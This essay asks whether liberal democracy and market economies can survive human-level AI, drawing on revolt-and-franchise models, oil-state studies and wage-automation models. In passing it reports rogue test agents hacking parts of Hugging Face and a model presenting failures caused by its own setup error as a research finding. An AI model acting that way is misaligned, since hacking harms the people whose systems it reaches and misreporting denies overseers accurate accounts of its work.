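# Can liberal democracy survive alongside human-level artificial intelligence?

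## What does the question mean, and what would count as survival?

In a liberal democracy, citizens elect their rulers at regular intervals and can remove them, and the law and individual rights limit what those rulers can do. Democratic capitalism combines liberal democracy with private property, competitive markets and paid work as most people's source of income. Both developed when only people could do work that required thought. Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that can now do some of that work, and scholars, technologists and politicians disagree about whether elections, rights and markets can survive it. They disagree partly about facts and forecasts, but much of the disagreement comes from using "democracy" and "survive" to mean different things.

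The institutions of liberal democracy depend on one another. Elections let the public remove a government without bloodshed, but they need free speech so that voters can hear the opposition's case. Rights protect whoever lost the last election, and independent courts, whose judges a government cannot sack for ruling against it, make officials respect those rights. Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, describes the liberal part of liberal democracy as individual rights, autonomy and people's ability to choose their own destiny. All of this requires a state strong enough to enforce the law and a society strong enough to resist the state, a balance that Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call the narrow corridor.

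The economic parts also matter politically. Property gives people something to live on that doesn't come from the government. Competition lets customers and employees go elsewhere. A wage provides income and is evidence that somebody needs the person who earns it. These arrangements arguably rest on a bargain, described by frmsaul (2026) in *Inequality &lt;&gt; Democracy &lt;&gt; ASI*, in which voters put up with inequality in return for economic growth, and governments give ordinary people a stake in that growth through tax-favoured pension accounts and subsidised mortgages. This is a forum writer's sketch, and voters may tolerate inequality for other reasons (many think people deserve what they earn). But if the sketch is even half right, the bargain is in trouble once AI does all the work and allocates all the capital, because inequality then produces no extra growth.

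### AGI, superintelligence and alignment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person or human organisation at nearly all of these tasks.

Other writers define AGI differently, and whether it already exists depends on the definition. Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, require a system only to match the median human, but at every cognitive function people now perform. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, requires it to perform as well as any human across a wide range of tasks. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, compares AI with experts, but only on intellectual tasks that a person can do at a computer. This excludes physical work and dealing with other people, and therefore most jobs. The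 restriction matters a lot for politics, because a government could use a system that meets Mollick's definition to process tax returns but not to patrol a street.

Aligned AI reliably pursues the aims its makers or owners intend. The definition applies whoever they are, so an AI perfectly aligned with a dictator would help the dictator. Carvalho illustrates this with a television cartoon in which a superintelligent yogurt takes over the United States. Carvalho sees the yogurt as the economic and political elite that AI will make powerful, though most viewers see it as AI itself. Carvalho therefore asks who will control the people who control the AI.

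The historian Harari (2018), in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, went further and advised readers to fear AI because it would probably always obey its human masters. AI has since proved less reliably obedient. In July 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), hundreds of rogue test agents belonging to the AI company OpenAI hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. But Harari's worry requires only that AI obey well enough, and often enough, to be useful to a ruler.

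### What AI can do in December 2026

AI has now proved the Riemann hypothesis, for over a century and a half the most famous open problem about prime numbers. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, cites the proof to illustrate how fast AI is advancing, since two years earlier the field was dealing with chatbots. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September, the newsletter Latent Space reported that it scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, which consists of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software, at roughly 40 minutes a task. OpenAI has since released a successor. Its competitor Anthropic said that its model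 Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's codebase in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, had early access to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, and gave it jobs from unrelated fields. When told to launch a business, the model screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter telling equipment sales reps about upcoming parks and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to fill the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. When asked to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, the model produced an accurate but dull version, then a childish one, and a good one only after more complaints. Each repair took minutes, but Mollick had to point out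 every problem. Mollick called the model "almost" AGI, or "jagged" AGI, meaning that it is expert in most areas but has weaknesses that are hard to predict and mostly involve taste and judgment.

A more systematic test supports the same conclusion. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models the regular work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, and graded the results as they would grade an employee's. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, where 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a text limit for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as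 a key finding about the models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch tried again with newer systems and none of the six met the employee standard.

AGI, meaning AI that matches skilled people at nearly everything, has not arrived, but it would be odd to call it remote. Change can also be more abrupt than the Epoch score suggests. A task that AI does 65% well still needs a person to check and fix the work, and that need ends only when the score gets high enough. Basic chart-making at Epoch has already reached that point. Hong and colleagues dropped it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time.

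Buterin divides expectations about AI into two schools. One expects a technological revolution on the scale of industrialisation that still leaves much for people to do. The other thinks superintelligence powerful enough to destroy the world may be less than three years away. If the first school is right, democracy faces a hard adjustment of a kind it has been through before, whereas the future the second school expects has no precedent.

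### Why earlier machines are a poor guide

Machines have put people out of work for two centuries, and democracy spread over the same period. Carvalho gives four reasons to expect AI to be different: it automates cognitive tasks, is general-purpose, scales worldwide, and matters to national security.

The point about cognitive tasks is the most important. The machines of the industrial revolution took over manual jobs that people were never especially good at, and workers could move up what Carvalho calls the cognitive ladder, into tasks that needed intelligence. AI competes for those tasks too, and there may be no higher ones left for workers to move into. Harari made the same argument in 2018, saying that people have manual and cognitive skills, and that nobody knows of a third kind in which they will always have an edge. The Epoch results suggest that some cognitive tasks are still left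 for people. So does an observation by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, quoted in The Harvard Crimson. He said that someone who believed in human obsolescence five or ten years ago, if told what today's AI can do, would have predicted far more joblessness than there is. That is good evidence about the pace of job loss so far, but weaker evidence about whether any cognitive tasks will remain for people in the end.

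AI is also general-purpose. A power loom only weaves cloth, whereas the model that drafted Mollick's business plan also rebuilt Auden's course. Carvalho notes that the physical equivalent would be a mobile robot able to do most household and factory work, which the industrial revolution never came close to producing. A company that sells an input nearly every other business needs has unusual market power, and an AI company has even more because it can serve customers anywhere with an internet connection. Carvalho expects that a few firms in Silicon Valley and China could come to "control a large part of the world's cognitive labor force". This step is weaker than the others, as Carvalho partly concedes, because the concentration may not happen if competitors can easily catch up with the best models.

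Governments used to take control of factories only in major wars, as when Ford's plants switched from making cars to making bombers. AI has military uses in peacetime too, so a state has a constant national security reason to work closely with its AI companies. In a democratic capitalist country, big firms and the state are supposed to be separate powers that can check each other, and a permanent partnership would weaken that check.

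Carvalho calls the catastrophe the paper explores a "tail risk" and accepts that AI may turn out to be like earlier automation. The four features establish only enough to make the question worth asking, because a loom could not replace a clerk, a judge or a soldier, any of whom could refuse an order.

### From Harari to the dispute of 2026

Harari's essay in The Atlantic in October 2018 brought the question to a wide audience. It treats democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing information, with democracy spreading information and decisions among many people and institutions and dictatorship concentrating them in one place. In the twentieth century nobody could process all the information at the centre fast enough to decide well, which is one reason the Soviet economy fell behind the American. AI can do this, and it learns better from one huge pool of data than from many small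 ones, so centralization might change from a handicap for dictatorships into an advantage. Harari also warns that people who lose their economic value may lose their political power with it, and that "it is much harder to struggle against irrelevance than against exploitation."

Harari thought human intelligence would far exceed that of computers in numerous fields for at least a few more decades. Within eight years, by Mollick's account, humans were ahead only in some areas of taste and judgment. Harari's error makes the question more urgent, but it doesn't show that the argument about dictatorship is right.

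Lazar, a philosopher, and Pascal, a former White House adviser, saw the danger in the public itself rather than in tyrants. If AGI is safe and does what people ask, they argued, it will probably be better than people at designing, applying and enforcing rules, so clubs, workplaces and government agencies will have good reason to let it. Once it carries out tasks, they will be tempted to let it choose the tasks and then set the priorities, all without anyone seizing power. Human supervisors would be a poor safeguard, because decades of experience with automation show that people left to watch a machine fail to step in at the critical moment. Lazar and Pascal also objected to the decision to pursue AGI at all, which a handful of people at a few companies had made without the agreement of any electorate. They were writing in early 2024 and called existing systems "undoubtedly far from AGI",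 which few people would say now.

By late 2026 the heads of AI companies were arguing about this in public. Mills (2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*) reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent AI, an idea known as "handover". Castro (2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to say he wants to surrender free will.

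### A test with three levels

It is hard to give a yes-or-no answer about whether democracy survives in these scenarios. Harari imagines countries where "a facade of free choice and free voting" remains while the public controls less and less. In Lazar and Pascal's scenario, every institution could keep its name. Neither case looks like a coup or a healthy democracy, so it helps to separate three levels.

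1. The institutions exist on paper. The law provides for elections, courts, rights, property and markets, and the elections take place.
2. Citizens can remove their rulers and refuse them. A government that loses leaves office, and people who withhold their work, taxes, military service or obedience impose a real cost on whoever rules.
3. Citizens' choices still change what happens. Different votes lead to different policies, and the policies make a difference to how people live.

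A country can easily qualify as a liberal democracy on paper. Even the Soviet constitution of 1936 promised free speech and universal suffrage. The written laws are still worth checking, because a country that abolishes elections is no longer a liberal democracy.

The level of removal and refusal has two parts because informal powers have always backed formal ones. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explicit control, such as voting and consumer choice, from the implicit control people have because economies and states cannot run without them. AI could remove implicit control while leaving explicit control untouched. Dickens describes the result as a society in which, after superintelligence, people would have civil liberties only because its controllers allowed them. Such a country might hold fair elections for decades, but it would still fail at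 this level because nothing would stop the controllers from changing their minds.

At the level of effect, the test is whether a change of government changes anything else. Voters might throw out one party and find that its successor relies on the same AI systems, takes the same advice and makes the same decisions. They might also become unable to tell whether anything has changed. Harari's more recent fear, which Castro quotes, is that within five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore", in finance, politics or science. People in that position can still vote, but they can't connect their vote to a result they wanted.

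Success at the third level, where citizens' preferences change what happens, counts only if the second level also holds and citizens can replace their rulers. A kindly autocrat, or an AI whose makers aligned it with the wishes of the whole public, might study what citizens want and provide it more faithfully than any parliament. Life under such a ruler might be pleasant, but it would not be liberal democracy, because citizens could not remove the ruler. Some theorists of democracy, following the economist Joseph Schumpeter, would stop at the second level because they define democracy as a peaceful way to replace rulers. That seems too little here, since the procedure loses its purpose if replacing rulers has no effect on anything else.

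The same levels apply to the economy. Property and markets can exist in law even when most people have nothing to sell that anyone wants to buy, and the right to resign is of no use to a worker whom no employer needs.

No existing democracy does perfectly on the second and third levels. Money buys influence, and plenty of elections change little. The fair comparison is with how democracies perform now, and AI could also improve on that. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) describes citizens using AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' own past statements, which now takes time and expertise. This would help at the third level, because better-informed votes are more likely to bring about what voters intend. Whether it would help at the second level depends on what made rulers give way to voters in the first place.

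## Why did rulers ever share power with the people they ruled?

One influential answer is that rulers shared power because they needed the people they ruled and had reason to fear them. A king at war depended on his subjects for taxes and soldiers, and a factory earned nothing while its workers were on strike. Carvalho writes that capital and labour have depended on each other throughout history, and that AI and robots could end this. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) likewise describes liberal institutions as a balance that depends on the technology of the time and is not guaranteed to last.

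In an early example, England's Parliament deposed James II in 1688 with the help of a Dutch army. Because it could not count on the Dutch to come back, it changed the rules while it was strong, so that parliaments would meet regularly and control taxation. The Crown gained the ability to borrow more, because many of its lenders sat in Parliament and could make sure they were repaid. A small minority still ruled, and before 1832 less than 10% of British adults could vote.

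Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Our Argument*, explain power-sharing by noting that informal power, which comes from the ability to use force or cause disruption, tends to be temporary. Strikers run out of money, crowds go home and armies demobilise. People who hold informal power therefore want something that will outlast it, most obviously the vote.

### A model of revolt and the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson turn this idea into a mathematical model in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, the book that contains the chapter *Our Argument*. In the model, a rich elite governs a poor majority. The rich receive a share θ of national income, and a revolt would destroy a share μ of it. After a revolt, the poor would divide the rest and the rich would get nothing. The poor therefore have 1 − θ of the original income now and would have 1 − μ after a revolt, so they gain from revolting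 whenever θ is greater than μ.

In an invented country with an income of 100, a tenth of the people are rich. They have 60 (θ = 0.6), and the poor have 40. A revolt would destroy 40 (μ = 0.4) and leave the other 60 to the poor. The poor would then have 60 instead of 40, so their threat to revolt is credible.

The rich could try to buy the poor off by promising a 50% tax on everybody, with the revenue shared equally. Ignoring the waste that taxes cause, the poor would pay 20 and get back 45, which leaves them with 65, more than the 60 they would get from a revolt. But the rich still set the taxes, and they can cancel this one once the danger has passed. If the poor think the promise has a probability p of holding, it is worth 40 + 25p to them, which is at least 60 only if p is at least 0.8. If p is lower, the rich have to give the poor something they can't easily take back, so they extend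 the vote and let the poor majority set the tax.

The elite can also use force. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, repression destroys a share of income, κ. The basic version assumes that repression always works, so the elite only compares how much it would keep under each option.

| Outcome | Rich | Poor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rich rule and concede nothing | 60 | 40 |
| Revolt that destroys 40% of income | 0 | 60 |
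| Democracy with a 50% tax | 35 | 65 |
| Repression that destroys 10% of income | 54 | 36 |

Democracy costs the rich 25 of their 60 units, so they prefer repression whenever the share of those units they would lose by repressing, κ, is below about 0.42. Extending the vote makes sense for them only if the poor would gain from a revolt and repression would cost the rich more than democracy.

Suppose that automated security forces make revolt so destructive, or so hard to organise, that μ rises to 0.95. Even if the rich take 90% of all income, the poor have 10 and would have only 5 after a revolt, so they do not revolt. Security machines would probably also make repression cheaper, which may be the more important change. With κ at 0.1, the elite in the original example represses even though the poor would gain from a successful revolt. Either change alone removes the elite's reason for sharing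 power.

Greater inequality makes the poor keener to revolt, but it also gives the rich more to lose from democracy and so more reason to use force. Acemoglu and Robinson model both effects and find that countries democratise at middling levels of inequality. They use this result to explain why Singapore, which was fairly equal, faced little pressure to democratise, while the elites of El Salvador and apartheid South Africa fought democracy for decades.

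The model treats the poor as a single player, but in reality each person decides whether to join a revolt. Each would rather let others face the soldiers, since even those who stay home benefit if the revolt succeeds. Successful movements have dealt with this by rewarding those who take part. The Viet Minh, the communist-led movement that fought French rule in Vietnam, gave land to peasants who cooperated, even though its leaders favoured collective farms. The model also leaves out the army's ability to choose whether to obey. In Romania in December 1989, the regime ordered the army against demonstrators, and the army changed sides.

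In an earlier version of the model, if the poor can threaten revolt nearly all the time, the elite has to keep redistributing, which makes its promises believable and lets it avoid giving up power. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, think this explains why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state long before it got real democracy. (A later note, Acemoglu and Robinson (2018), in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise?*, corrects the proposition behind this result, but the German contrast is historical and doesn't depend on the algebra.) On this reasoning, people most need secure political rights when they are strong now but expect to be weak later, which describes workers who expect AI to replace them.

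It is harder to say whether rights won in this way outlast the weakness that led rulers to grant them. Acemoglu and Robinson give reasons to expect democracy to last. After the British reform of 1867, for example, the Conservatives and Liberals built national networks of clubs and organisers. These networks would have been worthless without elections, and they made it easier to mobilise people to defend elections. But in the same book, Acemoglu and Robinson treat coups as a permanent possibility and say democracy lasts only where elites have no strong incentive to overthrow it.

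### Did fear of revolt extend the vote?

The British record fits the theory fairly well. The Reform Act of 1832 followed two decades of riots and raised the electorate to 813,000, but still excluded some 23 million people. In the 1850s Lord John Russell tried several times to extend the vote, but the House of Commons, facing no serious unrest, saw no need. An economic slump and the Hyde Park riots of 1866 preceded the Reform Act of 1867, which increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Another act in 1884 doubled it. The link between unrest and reform was more direct elsewhere. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, and Germany became a full democracy in 1919 after military defeat and mutiny.

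A famous quotation from the prime minister, Earl Grey, is weaker evidence than it looks. Acemoglu and Robinson quote him as saying that he wanted reform in order to prevent revolution. Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, checked the parliamentary record and found that the quotation joins remarks from two different occasions. Osborne also argues that by "revolution" Grey meant a wholesale change in the electoral system, including universal suffrage, and not an uprising. Read in context, the remarks show Grey offering a modest reform to prevent a bigger one. He was still conceding under pressure, but the quotation doesn't show that he feared an uprising. The evidence of riots doesn't depend on the quotation, and more riots broke out when the House of Lords rejected the bill in October 1831.

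Another weakness of historical cases is that the same hidden cause might produce both riots and reform. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2011) addresses this by measuring the threat of revolution in each European country from 1820 to 1938 by revolutionary events in other countries, giving more weight to those close in distance or language. A revolt in Paris could alarm the government in Brussels, but Belgian politics had not caused it. One test examined how this threat affected the share of potential voters who had the vote, comparing each country with itself over time and removing shocks common to all countries. Another examined how it affected the chance of a reform in a given year. Both tests strongly supported the threat theory. Rising incomes, education and urban growth, which other theories emphasise, explained little.

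The method assumes that foreign revolutions mattered because they frightened elites, but they also spread ideas and persuaded people at home that change was possible. Aidt and Jensen control for some kinds of learning from abroad, but they probably haven't separated the effects of fear and inspiration completely. I think there is good evidence that unrest hastened the extension of the vote in Europe, but not that it was the only reason elites gave way.

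Extending the vote changed what governments did. British taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900. Acemoglu and Robinson also cite estimates that income inequality in England and Wales peaked around 1871 and then fell sharply, though historians dispute the figures. Democracy was probably not the only cause, since employers also wanted workers who could read.

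### Armies, taxes and factories

War gives ordinary people unusual leverage, because the government has armed them and can't do without them. The sociologist Göran Therborn pointed out in 1977 that many countries democratised just after a war, and Aidt and Jensen found some statistical evidence that war led to wider voting rights. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage followed twenty countries over two centuries and found that those that mobilised mass armies taxed the rich much more heavily. They attribute this to the argument that if the state conscripts the poor to fight, it is only fair to make the rich pay.

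But a ruler's need for soldiers is not enough to produce democracy. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union raised some of the largest armies in history and gave their soldiers no say. A dictatorship that can shoot deserters and control what soldiers hear may not need to bargain for their service.

Factory work has a similar and perhaps more lasting effect, because it brings together large numbers of people who can stop production. Sam van Noort, another political scientist, tested this in *Industrialization and Democracy* (2024) with data on manufacturing employment in 145 countries between 1845 and 2015. Countries became more democratic as more of their people worked in manufacturing, even after van Noort accounted for fixed differences between countries, worldwide trends, income and inequality. The link held for becoming a democracy and for staying one.

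This is an average with large exceptions. China has the world's biggest manufacturing workforce and is not a democracy. Manufacturing has shrunk to less than a tenth of employment in the United States and Britain, yet both still hold competitive elections. This may not show that democracy can outlive the conditions that produced it, because most of the people who left the factories found other jobs, so employers and governments still needed them. No country has yet been in a position where employers and governments no longer needed the workers who lost their jobs.

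Acemoglu and Robinson ended their 2006 book by calling the future of democracy bright, for three reasons: globalisation, the end of the Cold War, and the rising value of workers' skills compared with land and machines. They argued that the rising value of skills would narrow the gap between elites and citizens and make politics less bitter. If AI makes skills less valuable, the same reasoning counts against a bright future for democracy.

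### Oil as a test

Oil states are the nearest thing to an experiment. A government funded by oil gets its money from a few wells and a small workforce, so it can do without most of its citizens' taxes. Writers on the "intelligence curse" expect income from AI to have the same effect. How strong the comparison is depends on whether oil really does harm democracy, which political scientists have debated for twenty-five years.

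Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) started the modern debate. It compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. Ross found support for three explanations. Oil governments could keep taxes low and spend freely, which weakened demands for representation. They could also spend more on their security forces. Finally, oil states could get rich without the education and the shift into skilled work that helped people organise elsewhere.

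Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that comparing countries proves little. Saudi Arabia, for example, might have been a monarchy even without oil. They gathered records going back as far as 1800 and tested whether each country became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. In general it did not, and in some of their results greater reliance was associated with more democracy.

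Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that studying the whole period together hides a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies ran much of the world's oil industry and kept a large part of the profit. Then governments nationalised the wells, prices soared, and the money went to rulers. When Andersen and Ross reran the Haber and Menaldo analysis and allowed the effect to change after that decade, oil did make transitions to democracy less likely. I think this is the most useful result in the dispute, because it shows that oil's effect on democracy depends on whether the ruler or a foreign company receives the income.

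Another 2014 study, *The Political Resource Curse* by David Wiens, Paul Poast and William Roberts Clark, helps explain why Norway stayed democratic after it found oil. Using data from 1816 to 2006, they found that dependence on resource income made autocracies less likely to become democratic but had no clear effect on whether existing democracies survived. Norway had given all men the vote by 1898 and all women by 1913. When companies struck oil in the North Sea in 1969, the country already had voters, courts and an honest civil service to decide what to do with the money.

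Norway shows that a democracy can receive a huge income that owes little to its citizens' work and remain a democracy. This suggests that institutions built before the money arrives make a great difference. But although Norway's government depends less on its citizens' taxes, it still needs their work. Hospitals, schools, shops and the army all run on people, most adults have jobs, and a general strike would bring the country to a halt. Norway therefore doesn't show whether democracy could survive if the government didn't need its citizens for anything.

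Kuwait is a closer match in some ways, because foreigners without votes do most of the private-sector work. Its citizens live well on oil money and state jobs, and they had an elected parliament until the emir suspended it in 2024.

Even oil production has needed workers. In December 2002, managers and employees of Venezuela's state oil company began a two-month strike against President Hugo Chávez that crippled the economy. Chávez outlasted the strike and fired about 18,000 of them. If AI had run the wells, the oil would have kept flowing.

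### Other reasons for sharing power

If rulers sometimes shared power for reasons unrelated to needing their people, democracy might survive after that need is gone. Some of the rival explanations are much more reassuring than others.

Some historians attribute reform to quarrels within the elite. In 1867 Benjamin Disraeli, a Conservative, passed a wider extension of the vote than the Liberal bill he had helped to defeat the year before. He may have wanted the new voters' support, but Acemoglu and Robinson doubt it, because the act increased the electorate by 145% in the towns, where his party was weak, and only 45% in the counties, where it was strong, and the Conservatives lost the next election. The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that much of the British elite wanted a larger electorate because politicians would then have to offer public goods, such as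 clean water, instead of favours for a few. Neither motive requires workers to be economically useful. Rival factions could still court voters in an automated economy, but only while votes decide who governs, and elites will want shared public goods only while they live in the same cities as everyone else. Elite motives also need not lead to democracy, since rich people who fear the state may want courts and a parliament to protect their own property, as in 1688, without extending the vote.

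International pressure mattered in some places. The Allies imposed democracy on West Germany and Japan, and the European Union required it of countries that wanted to join. Such pressure could protect people whose labour has no value at home, as long as the powerful states remain democratic. If AI weakens democracy in those states first, the pressure would stop or reverse.

Religion may also have made democracy more likely over a longer period. In *The Missionary Roots of Liberal Democracy* (2012), the sociologist Robert Woodberry found that the historical presence of Protestant missionaries statistically accounts for about half of the variation in democracy across Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. He argues that missionaries who wanted converts to read the Bible spread printing, schooling and voluntary associations. Missionaries may also have gone to places where democracy was already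 more likely to develop, although Woodberry tries to control for this. A belief that every soul matters does not depend on people earning wages. The associations would also last as long as people kept joining them, but their political strength came partly from their members' ability to strike or refuse to pay.

The most hopeful explanation, that people came to believe everyone deserves a vote, doesn't account for the timing on its own. Acemoglu and Robinson note that educated Europeans had been reading Rousseau and Paine for decades before most of them conceded anything, and that Sweden and Germany held out long after Britain and France. But they admit that their own theory works less well for women. British suffragettes broke the law and planted bombs without ever threatening a revolution, and Acemoglu and Robinson attribute their victory mainly to changed attitudes, helped by women's entry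 into paid work.

Women's suffrage is a large exception, since women are half of the adult population. It means that people who already have power can extend it to others whom they don't greatly fear. But the men who gave their wives and sisters the vote lost little income by it, because it did not shift much money from rich to poor, and they still needed women's work at home and increasingly outside it. If the owners of an automated economy let everyone else keep the vote, they would be accepting heavy taxes imposed by people who had no other power over them.

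## What happens to citizens' bargaining power if AI does most of the work?

Bargaining power is what people can obtain because others need their work, taxes, military service or obedience. Work matters most in ordinary times, partly because taxes on wages pay for much of what governments do. A good measure of workers' power is the damage they could do by stopping work, and that damage can shrink even while their wages rise.

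### How workers can become richer and weaker

Suppose an economy uses only two inputs, workers (L) and machines (M), with AI counted among the machines. Economists often describe its output, Y, with this formula:

Y = [0.4 × M^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.6 × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weights mean that with one unit of each input, the owners of machines receive 40% of income and the workers' part, called the labour share, is 60%. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace one input with the other. If σ is 2 and wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines, firms use 2% more machines per worker.

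Suppose the number of workers stays at 1 while the number of machines rises from 1 to 100. With σ at 2, the exponent inside the brackets is a half, so the brackets contain 0.4 × √100 + 0.6 = 4.6. Output is 4.6 squared, or about 21.2. The labour share falls from 60% to 0.6 ÷ 4.6, or about 13%, but total wages more than quadruple, from 0.6 to about 2.8 (13% of 21.2).

With σ at 0.5, machines are of little use without people to work alongside them. Multiplying the number of machines by a hundred raises output to only about 1.7 times its starting level, and workers receive 99% of it. The dividing line is σ = 1, where the labour share stays at 60% however many machines there are.

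Setting L to zero in the same formula gives the cost of a general strike. Each table cell shows the value with 1 machine and then with 100.

| σ | Output | Total wages | Labour share | Output lost in a general strike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 → 1.7 | 0.6 → 1.6 | 60% → 99% | 100% → 100% |
| 1 | 1 → 6.3 | 0.6 → 3.8 | 60% → 60% | 100% → 100% |
| 2 | 1 → 21.2 | 0.6 → 2.8 | 60% → 13% | 84% → 24% |
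| Perfect substitutes | 1 → 40.6 | 0.6 → 0.6 | 60% → 1.5% | 60% → 1.5% |

When σ is 2, workers earn more than four times as much as before, but a strike by all of them would reduce the economy's output by only a quarter. They can buy more, but they have less political power. Nobody knows which row describes AI, and the right row may change as people need to check AI's work less.

### When automation lowers wages

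In this formula, extra machines never reduce wages, but wages fall when machines become able to do tasks that only people could do before. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model this by dividing all work into tiny tasks and ranking them by how much computing power a machine needs for each. Machines can do every task below a threshold, which rises steadily as technology improves. The tasks complement each other, so having a lot of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another.

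If the stock of machines stays the same, automation raises wages by increasing output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also lowers wages by crowding workers into fewer tasks. The first effect is stronger early on, so wages rise before they fall. In one example, with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise almost sevenfold by the time machines can do about 82% of tasks, then fall back to where they began by the time machines can do 91%. A long rise in wages is therefore poor evidence that wages will keep rising.

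Over a longer period, a richer economy builds more machines, which makes human work scarce again and pushes wages up. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation, and simulate four versions of it.

| Scenario | Tasks that machines take over | Wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, with some always left | Rise with output, at about 2% a year |
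| AGI in 20 years | All | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| AGI in 5 years | All | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many at once, with a long tail left to people | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

With the paper's chosen parameter values, wages collapse to a little over a third of their starting level. In the AGI scenarios, wages then stay there while the economy grows by 18% a year.

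The speed of automation matters even if some tasks always remain for people. With the same values, faster automation speeds up wage growth as long as the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 9% a year. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but more slowly than the economy, so the labour share falls towards zero. (The paper gives the limit as one, which must be a slip, since the labour share falls when wages grow more slowly than output.) Above 18%, wages stop growing.

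The wage collapse in the AGI scenarios depends on the assumption that no human task is infinitely complex. Korinek and Suh defend this by arguing that the brain has finite computing capacity, which is hard to dispute. For political purposes, a weaker assumption is that a single typical household owns all the capital and does all the work. Such a household would barely notice the wage collapse because it would receive the profits. In an extension with workers of different skills, a shrinking group of superstars earns ever more while automation devalues everyone else's work, so any remaining bargaining power would belong to those few workers.

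### Why the cost of computing caps wages

If AI can do an accountant's job perfectly with $5 of compute an hour, no employer who cares only about the result will pay an accountant more than $5 an hour. *We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) extends this reasoning to a whole economy. Restrepo, an economist at Yale who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, assumes that AGI can do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute and that the supply of compute grows without limit. Markets in the model are competitive, so workers and owners of compute earn what they add to output.

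Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work (such as producing energy, growing food, advancing science and keeping order), which must increase for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work (such as crafts, hospitality or live performance), which need not. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, sometimes with people working alongside it. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only because they do it for less than the compute would cost.

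Wages therefore stay positive but stop rising with the economy, and the labour share falls towards zero. Restrepo puts the capacity of a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that of all the world's computers at about 10^21, equal to only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. This outcome would be a long way off if AI needed as much compute as a brain, but AI already does a lot of office work with far less, and Restrepo cites an estimate that computing capacity could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second.

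Restrepo also argues that AGI cannot make workers as a group poorer. If it did, some of them could set up a zone without AGI, work as they did before and earn their old wages. This is consistent with the collapse that Korinek and Suh predict. In their model, wages are the same when machines can do everything as when they can do nothing, and higher in between, where people work with machines that cannot replace them. Today's workers are in between, but Restrepo's comparison starts from an economy with no compute, so it does not rule out a fall in their wages. In *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) similarly argue that going from today's partial automation to full automation might not benefit workers. The zone would also have to outbid AI companies for land and energy.

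How abruptly wages change depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough can eliminate a type of work at once, and workers who had only that task left take a sudden pay cut. Such sudden changes would divide workers politically, because those whose tasks AI can't yet do would earn large temporary premiums while other workers' wages fell.

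Restrepo ends by arguing that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI world "we would not be missed." This comparison matters more for democracy than the wage results do.

### Would people still have work that others need?

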